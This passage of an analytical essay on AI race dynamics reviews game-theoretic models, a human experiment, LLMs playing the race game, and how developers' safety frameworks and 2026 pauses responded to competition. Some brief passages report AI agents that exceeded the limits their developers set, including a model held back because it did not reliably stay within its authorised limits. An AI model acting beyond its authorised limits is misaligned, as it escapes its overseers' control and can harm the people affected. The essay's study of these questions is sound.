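If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make developers choose the assumed research share. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race. The exact numbers are of little use to a reader who shares the typical researcher's view.

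Restraint by a single developer brings about a quarter of the benefit of a rule for everyone. If one of the three developers adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The Chicago economists are more hopeful about such commitments, but both papers imply that one developer's promise is a poor substitute for a common rule.

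Publishing research could do better in theory. If all developers shared every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear the full danger of its own research and slow to the pace of the common rule. This sharing goes much further than revealing test scores, which shows rivals who is ahead without helping them catch up. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their findings would also reach foreign competitors that the model does not include.

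Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies accepted safety controls and audits. Because the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, each has as much to gain from speeding up as before. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race.

The accord could still make the race safer. If every developer raised the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the developers would also race faster. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%. Gan treats the 54% as evidence of the accord's limits, but a reduction of 21 percentage points would be a very good result for a voluntary agreement. It is unclear whether the accord could lead to a reduction like that, because it doesn't ask companies for a particular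 amount of safety research, and the model does not measure how well audits work.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. If the description is right, an agreement to slow down will collapse unless somebody enforces it.

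*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries, such as the United States and China, each choose between normal development and accelerated development, which neglects safety. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, less than one half, of reaching AGI first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

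Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is.

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 20% for x, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the game changes when c exceeds 24.

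| What the two countries do | A country's payoff if c is 10 | A country's payoff if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop normally | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

If the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but if the cost is 40, it does best by copying its rival. At the higher cost, two careful countries can trust each other without punishment, because neither wants to accelerate alone. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a coordination game like this, it therefore matters a great deal whether each country can verify what the other is doing.

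The result also depends on an assumption, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. Suppose instead that, in the first case, the second country to accelerate lowers both countries' payoffs by another 30. Each then gets 20 if both accelerate, but a country that stays careful while its rival accelerates gets 26. Each country now does better by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken, so probably only one will accelerate.

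When countries face the same choice every year, each can punish a rival for accelerating by accelerating too, and that threat may keep both careful. But the arrival of AGI would end the game, so the more likely it is to arrive this year, the less a country has to fear from punishment next year. Agreements should therefore be easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the same two countries and finds that repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete.

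*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares building a superhuman AI with nobody building one. If winning is worth W, doom is a loss of D and the probability of doom is q, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is less than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides would rather pause if they can be sure the other will. Several leaders of AI companies have given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible.

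The argument usefully corrects the idea that racing is always rational, but it requires the important players to agree about the odds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk at 20% wants everyone to pause, while one that puts it at 5% expects to gain from building alone, and its rivals know this. A single optimist can therefore turn the stag hunt back into a race, just as Polborn's most eager player sets the level of recklessness for everyone. A commenter on the post also pointed out that winning may be worth more to the people in charge than the author assumes, since they might hope superhuman AI would save them from ageing and death.

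*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the separate objection that racing provokes rivals to race. A country that launches a crash programme gives its rival a reason to start one too, so racing may create part of the threat that justifies it. A payoff table misses this effect because it treats the rival's behaviour as given.

### Whether customers will pay for safety

In the models discussed so far, safety only slows a firm down. But companies also buy AI for its reliability, so a developer that works on safety may win customers. A bank, for example, does not want an AI system that leaks its records, and a software company does not want one that deletes its code.

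In the small model from the start of this section, even modest customer demand for safety can lower the risk of disaster. If effort on safety attracts customers a fifth as well as effort on speed, the risk falls from 33% to 17% with two firms and from 40% to 25% with three. If it attracts them a third as well, two firms put no effort into speed, and three put in only 10%.

Customers pay for safety they can notice. A bank will discover a data leak, but it can't tell whether a model carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping somebody make a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Some safety work also has commercial value, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both more useful and less dangerous, but testing for rare catastrophes has much less. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, makes the related point that how a developer makes money may raise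 or lower its users' demand for safety.

Commercial reasons for caution can also weaken quickly. Concern for its reputation helped keep Google from releasing LaMDA, but only as long as Google thought it had little to lose by waiting.

### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

Developers would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else, which ought to make them careful. In the small model, all a firm loses in a disaster is the prize it would have won. If any disaster also does every firm harm equal to the value of winning, the risk with three firms falls from 40% to 25%. If the harm to each firm is nine times the value of winning, the risk falls to about 6%.

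So fear of a disaster makes the race much safer in this model. But with three firms and the higher cost of a disaster, each firm still expects to lose a quarter of the prize's value by racing. All three would be better off if nobody built the product. But a firm that dropped out would leave the other two racing with a 5% risk of disaster, and would expect to lose 43% of the prize's value. Each firm therefore stays in, for the same reason as the firms in the Chicago model.

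Fear also restrains firms less when a small lead decides the race. In the version just described, a firm with twice a rival's speed is twice as likely to win. If the same advantage made it about a thousand times as likely to win, the risk with three firms would return to 40%, even though a disaster would still be nine times as bad as winning is good. Polborn proves more generally that a decisive enough contest leads all players to drop every restriction, however much they fear a catastrophe.

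People have gone ahead before with projects they feared could end in disaster. Polborn recalls Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk destroying humanity. Compton later decided to go on unless the chance of destroying the earth was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, since the real question was whether the physicists' model was right. Polborn also mentions a later hydrogen bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

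The danger of the AI race depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of commercial leadership, compared with 33% if all three are level. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while making it twice as decisive raises the chance to 81%.

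Leads in the 2026 market do not look very decisive, since they were short and Google kept its users even when its models fell behind. But developers choose their safety effort based on the race they expect, which may differ from the current one. A company that thinks AI will soon speed up AI development may believe that the next lead will last, and would then cut more corners than if it expected the market to stay the same.

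## How being ahead or behind changes a developer's caution

While Google was behind in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had one fewer rival close enough to hurry them. If developers rush less when they have fewer close rivals, a slow incumbent is good for safety. But Google intended to catch up, and a company trying to catch up may skip precautions it would have taken if it were ahead.

Comparing these effects requires a model in which developers can react to each other during the race. In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research, so none can speed up when a rival pulls ahead or wait when a rival falls back.

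### A leader that waits for safety to catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit will slow down without a government making them. Each firm watches the other and can change speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and full speed, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. The threshold represents the state of research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared. While both firms are below it, no disaster can happen. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause does not remove that danger immediately, because the overly capable model still exists, but it gives the threshold time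 to catch up.

Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Both may race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader may go past the threshold by a distance it chooses, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both wait for safety to catch up and then advance only as fast as safety does.

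The follower always races, even though the strategy is meant to slow things down, because only the most capable model creates danger here and a follower adds none by catching up.

### When slowing down pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit by 20% and cuts its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, each firm discounts future profit by 15% a year, and the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold.

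If two level firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow to the speed of safety, profits grow by 5%, so caution costs each firm 5 percentage points a year. A leader that slows while its rival races on gives up 10 points, half of what its own work would have added. Slowing together is worthwhile if the annual danger is above 5%. If the rival will never slow, slowing is worthwhile only when the danger is above 10%, and only for a leader, because a level rival would push the frontier past the threshold anyway.

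In general, let g be the speed of safe development as a share of full speed, α the growth from a firm's own work, and β the damage from its rival's work. The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The table gives a firm's value as the worth of its future profits, measured in years of current profit. That value is 10 years if both firms pace from the threshold.

| Annual danger above the threshold | Each firm's value if both race | Stable outcome | Longest secrecy that pacing can survive |
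|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | Racing | Pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 5.5% | 9.5 | Racing or pacing | About 1 year |
| 7% | 8.3 | Racing or pacing | About 4.7 years |
| 9% | 7.1 | Racing or pacing | About 14 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | Pacing | Any length |

Between the two limits, firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, the leader is about 7% better off than if it had raced. If the rival keeps racing, the leader is 1.5% worse off. So a leader will race if it doubts that its rival would slow down, even though it would risk only a small loss by waiting.

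A wide lead can make the leader less willing to wait for its rival. At a danger of 7%, a leader that slows alone gives up 10 points a year and saves 7, so it loses 3 points a year until its rival catches up. When the two pace together, the leader gives up 5 and saves 7, a net gain of 2. That gain justifies a short wait but not a long one. With these numbers, a leader at the threshold waits if its lead is below about 2.3 years of full-speed work, and otherwise races on.

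Pacing also fails when safety is too far behind. At the same 7%, two firms that are level with each other will pause if safety would take less than about 20 months to catch up with them. If it would take longer, they race, because they would lose growth by pausing and still be exposed to the danger. Firms that start worrying late may therefore have less reason to pause than if they had started early.

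Developers give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the limits in this example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. But if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain stable no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

In the basic model, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the resulting AI model, after a fixed delay. A firm can now agree to pace, race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. The rival will race once it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

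The last column of the table shows how long the delay can be before cheating becomes worthwhile. If firms could hide their work for no more than a few months, secrecy would make pacing fail in this example only where the danger was barely above 5%. A few months of hidden work would probably matter more if AI were speeding up its own development, since a small head start could then grow.

One remedy is to let outsiders see unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an independent evaluator, such as the testing group METR, to follow a developer's internal research. This would shorten or remove the delay, but it would not change the behaviour of firms that prefer to race because they see so little danger.

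The model also assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Real developers disagree about the danger, and here too a single optimist can keep the race going. Firms in the model also can't raise the threshold by spending more on safety, because it rises on its own. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model is too pessimistic in assuming that firms don't care about harm to the public, since that concern would make pacing easier to sustain.

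### What people did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play companies in a technology race, and 340 finished. The players competed in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. They could see each other's progress and previous choice.

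If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the player's group.

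Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, compared with 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later. People's taste for gambling, tested before the race, did not predict their choices either.

The size of the prize helps explain why a higher risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe just once while the other always chooses Safe, the first player wins and can expect about 99 units, even with a maximum risk of 90%. But if both always choose Unsafe at that risk, each can expect only about 7 units.

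Players copied their opponents' unsafe choices. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. For example, a player with a 50% chance of switching after the opponent chose Safe would have a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, position had no clear effect. The main result only just passed the usual test for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it failed that test when the researchers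 left out each player's first choice. They had not planned this analysis before collecting the data.

The experiment may also understate the effect of falling behind. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who habitually took risks tended to be in front, which could hide some of the extra risk that players took because they were behind. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

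### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and varied much more from one player to another.

The effect of falling behind varied with the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When its instructions described a company boss who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position, unless its instructions described a different attitude to risk.

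These choices may not reflect much strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. The results also give no basis for ranking the companies that made the models, since a model's choices in a game do not show how its developer treats safety.

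### How far the experiment speaks for companies

The copying in the human experiment is probably a better guide to how companies behave than the exact percentages, which may not reflect how much risk a company would accept. An anonymous player with a few pounds at stake can choose Unsafe in seconds. A developer that wants to skip a safety test has to get past engineers, lawyers and executives, some of whom will object, and it may face lawsuits if things go wrong. But companies also watch their rivals closely, and an executive can use a competitor's release to win over those who object.

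Two features of the game make risk-taking more attractive than it would be for most companies. First, the final prize is much larger than everything a player earns along the way, and the smallest lead wins it. Leads in the AI market have so far been much less decisive. Second, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is behind can choose Unsafe knowing that the risk will matter only if they win. A real company whose model causes serious damage can lose customers and money even if it never takes the lead.

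On the other hand, a setback in the experiment harms only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm millions of people who had no say in it. A company that ignored those people would have less reason for caution than the players did. The experiment could therefore either understate or overstate how cautious companies would be.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when a laggard will deploy a technology it doesn't yet understand. In its model, two states compete for a decisive advantage. Each gains knowledge at random and can wait, deploy its most powerful version of the technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger.

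Enmity, e, has the same role as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, and winning leaves the winner's payoff unchanged.

As a simplified example, suppose a lagging developer is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. If we count the harm to the developer as 1 for a disaster and e for losing, the expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7e from deploying. It should therefore deploy if e is above one-third. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning, it should deploy only if e is above about two-thirds.

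A laggard that catches up understands the technology better, so it might be able to deploy something just as powerful with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 10%. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, if the rivals are bitter enough and the laggard is capable enough to gamble. A clear leader facing such a laggard may also take more risk, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

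When enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, the result reverses. The laggard sits out and the leader faces little pressure. If the laggard catches up, the race becomes more dangerous because both states are then willing to deploy. With very little enmity, both wait until they have mastered the technology.

A small improvement in safety can lead a cautious laggard to join the race. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard is willing to stay out when deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk between about 17% and 20%. Below 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then consider the technology safe enough to use.

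### What carries over from states to companies

Much of this reasoning also applies to racers that aren't states. Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster harms only the racer that causes it, and when there are more than two racers. If enmity and the laggard's capability are both moderate, a three-way race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. That arrangement resembles the summer of 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google.

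Enmity is harder to apply to companies. A state may fear losing its independence if it loses the race, whereas a losing company can buy its rival's technology, sell chips to that rival or find another business. Google already sells chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, so its enmity toward Anthropic should be low compared with that between two hostile states. The commercial race also has no obvious finish, so a company that falls behind this year can try again with its next model. These differences make a desperate gamble less likely, unless a company believes that the first developer to reach some level of AI will stay ahead permanently.

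### If one developer has a wide lead

The models disagree most about a developer that is far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a developer can be careful because it can slow down and still win. Stafford and colleagues likewise expect the least danger when the laggard has almost no chance. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader always gains from extending its lead, however large, and at moderate levels of danger a leader with more to give up is less willing to wait.

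If a leader shortened its safety tests as its lead grew, that would be evidence against the hopeful view. If it slowed down and let a distant rival catch up, that would be evidence against Fudenberg and Koh, unless the leader thought the danger was very high. No developer was that far ahead in late 2026, so the disagreement remains untested.

### If the race is close

In the autumn of 2026, the firms were closer to a tie. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms can either race or pace themselves, depending partly on whether each expects the other to hold back. It would be hard to reconcile the model with one firm staying slow for years while a level rival visibly raced ahead.

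Racing alone would be weak evidence of how much danger a firm sees. Firms may race because they see little danger, because they distrust each other, or because safety is already too far behind for a pause to be worthwhile. A firm that races while warning of great danger is therefore not necessarily insincere.

The experiment suggests that carelessness should spread between close rivals. If one developer cut its testing from eight weeks to four, the others should soon make similar cuts. If their testing times changed independently, the copying seen in the experiment would seem a poor guide to how companies behave. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that bitter rivals should become more careful as a capable laggard catches up, so shorter tests at that point would be evidence against the model.

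### If the follower is rich

Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that Google, which was behind in mid-2026, would work at full speed until it caught up, and then slow down if its rivals were also holding back. Google did move researchers and chips into coding while it was behind, but almost any theory would predict that. Its behavior after catching up would be a better test. If it raced past rivals that were visibly holding back, that would count against the model's cooperative outcome.

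Stafford and colleagues' reasoning suggests that Google was unlikely to gamble. A weaker model had little chance of winning a lasting lead, and Search and Google Cloud made falling behind bearable. If Google had released a model it had found dangerous in its own tests, that would have counted against the prediction. Google did hold back Gemini 3.5 Pro, but reportedly because the model performed too poorly, so the decision is not evidence of caution.

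Google's response to ChatGPT shows that a wealthy company that has fallen behind may not be patient, because it can feel desperate long before it is short of money. Google could easily afford to wait in early 2023, yet it sped up its reviews within weeks. The likely harm then was mostly embarrassment, so the episode does not show that Google would accept a risk of catastrophe.

Google's slowness probably makes the race a little safer while the company is content to stay behind, but that benefit can disappear quickly when it decides to catch up. A poorer company that is behind could lose its investors if its next model disappoints, so it has more reason to take risks.

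## What competition has done to safety practice

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. A developer that follows strict rules while its rivals ignore them may fall behind without making the world much safer, and all three companies raise this concern in their frameworks. Their conduct is harder to interpret, because some of it looks like corner-cutting under pressure, but in 2026 several developers also held models back even though this put them at some disadvantage.

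### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. But when OpenAI announced the framework, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards.

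OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, and it must announce any change to its own rules. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence that they are.

An invented example shows what this might permit. Suppose 1,000 people want an AI's help with a cyberattack. A rival's model refuses half of them, and those 500 then try OpenAI's equally capable model, which refuses 99%. In all, 505 attackers get help. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards to stop only 90%, the total would rise by about 9%, to 550. The framework doesn't specify whether that would be a meaningful increase. If OpenAI's model were more capable than the rival's, the case for loosening would be much weaker, because attackers could get help from it that they couldn't get elsewhere.

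The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet, since in this example stopping 51% would be enough. The condition on overall risk matters more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers are also to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and no special conditions apply to their doing so.

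Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). In OpenAI's defence, a company under enough pressure would probably weaken its rules anyway, and the clause at least obliges OpenAI to admit it.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. In September 2026 it judged that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model required stronger safeguards. But the company was late to update the framework, which it had expected to do before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it assessed Astra under the old version. OpenAI seems not to have been ready for Astra's abilities, which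 can happen in a fast race even if no rival is careless.

### Anthropic's narrower promise to wait

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It had always reserved the right to revise that promise, and did so in February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the change.

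Anthropic now promises to delay development for safety in only two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can make such an argument. It will then delay until it can match their precautions.

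Both promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it arrives when AI is helping to double the pace of AI progress. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation that appears most dangerous in formal models of racing.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also says this has not happened yet. It weakened its promise because it expected pressure from careless rivals.

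GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The timing gives this some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to be confident. Anthropic may have replaced the rule because it discouraged honesty, because it was about to become expensive to follow, or both.

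Anthropic can still pause at any time, and says it would strongly consider pausing even outside the two situations. But other developers can plan around a promise more easily than around Anthropic's discretion, so the old rule may have reassured them more.

### Google's more general reservation

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar escape clause. The February 2025 version says that some precautions have much less value to society unless all relevant developers take them, and that Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. One example would be protecting a model from theft, which achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

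| | When the developer may do less | What it still promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | To announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Anthropic | It has no significant lead, and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures | To carry out its own company plans and publish reports on the risks of its models |
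| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific to this situation |

Google's wording is the vaguest of the three, so a breach by Google would be the hardest to detect. OpenAI's wording is the most demanding. None of the three clauses proves that a company has lowered its standards, but the companies cite rivals' behaviour as the reason for them, so the link to competition is unusually clear.

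### How long OpenAI tested its models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but some had less than a week with OpenAI's upcoming model o3. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework appeared shortly after these reports.

The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and Sam Altman's earlier public comments partly support them. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong and inexpensive reasoning model, he welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This is good evidence that a rival affected OpenAI's timetable, though he did not mention cutting safety tests.

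OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its framework relies on automated tests for every model it covers, with slower expert studies where those seem necessary. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less new testing.

Whether a shorter test is worse depends on how much work testers do each day. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 3% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw on any given day. Its chance is 19% over a week and nearly 100% over six months. Ten such teams working separately for a week would have an 88% chance. More testers and automation can therefore make up for much of the lost time, but not when finding a flaw requires first learning how the model behaves. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were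 discovered only two months into testing.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it experimental. About three weeks passed before it published a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and critics said the first version lacked detail. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models, and it made further transparency promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

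Google said it had tested the model and that it published model cards when a model left the experimental stage. This explanation is weak because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competition probably contributed to the delay, since Google was releasing models much faster than it had before ChatGPT, when it kept LaMDA inside the company for more than a year. But a large company can also be late with a document because lawyers and several departments have to approve it. OpenAI, though much smaller, was also about three weeks late with the safety report for its deep research tool that February.

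A late document prevents outsiders from finding problems during the weeks when a new model spreads fastest, even if the tests were timely and careful. California has since passed a law that requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit that law and the European Union's rules. If the California law works, competition should have less effect on when developers publish and more on how much they disclose.

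### What outside ratings can tell us

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter controls. Its grades are based on experts' judgement of what companies disclose, so an open company can score better than an equally careful but secretive one. The grades predate the pauses of 2026.

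The safety ratings roughly follow the companies' positions in the market. Being behind may make a developer careless, but differences in the people who run the companies could also explain the order, since Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they had any products and Meta scored badly despite its enormous wealth. We can't determine from ratings taken at one moment whether the companies' market positions or their approaches to safety came first.

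### What developers held back in 2026

If competition always won, no developer would slow down without an order from a government. Several did in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for planned products, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | A security incident and Astra's growing abilities |
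| Summer | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Safety and security work after incidents |
| Disclosed in September | Meta | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A further incident |
| October | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
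| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Most of the incidents involved AI agents that exceeded the limits their developers had set. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the August slowdown as time to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI gave the length of the September pause in its own account in November, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarised.

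These decisions are evidence against the bleakest view of the race, though some are stronger evidence than others. After a serious incident, a developer may pause to avoid lawsuits, a hostile investigation or another embarrassing failure. Customers are also unlikely to want an agent that ignores its limits, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1. Concern about catastrophe could also have led to the same decisions.

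Anthropic delayed a Claude update in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company acted "proactively" and not because of an incident, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety work, and more than 100 others were on their way, which costs a company more than publishing an essay.

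Sceptics have reasons to doubt how much Anthropic gave up. Large training runs often start late for technical reasons, and a company can describe such a delay as caution. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei acknowledges they will make up for some of the lost time.

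Safety work also takes resources every day that a model is in training. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI has to run the monitoring on the chips it already uses, a ten-week training run would take twelve weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should also have to document the risks before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI accepts that this process slows its releases. A rival that skipped both the monitoring and the documentation would gain a little on OpenAI with every model, even if OpenAI never paused again.

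### Whether rivals gained from the pauses

OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It gives no figure for the harm, and the public record shows only a small and brief gain for its rivals.

The clearest candidate is Google's brief lead with Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 that month, and if it had, Carbon might never have come first. But OpenAI was back in the top two about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1.

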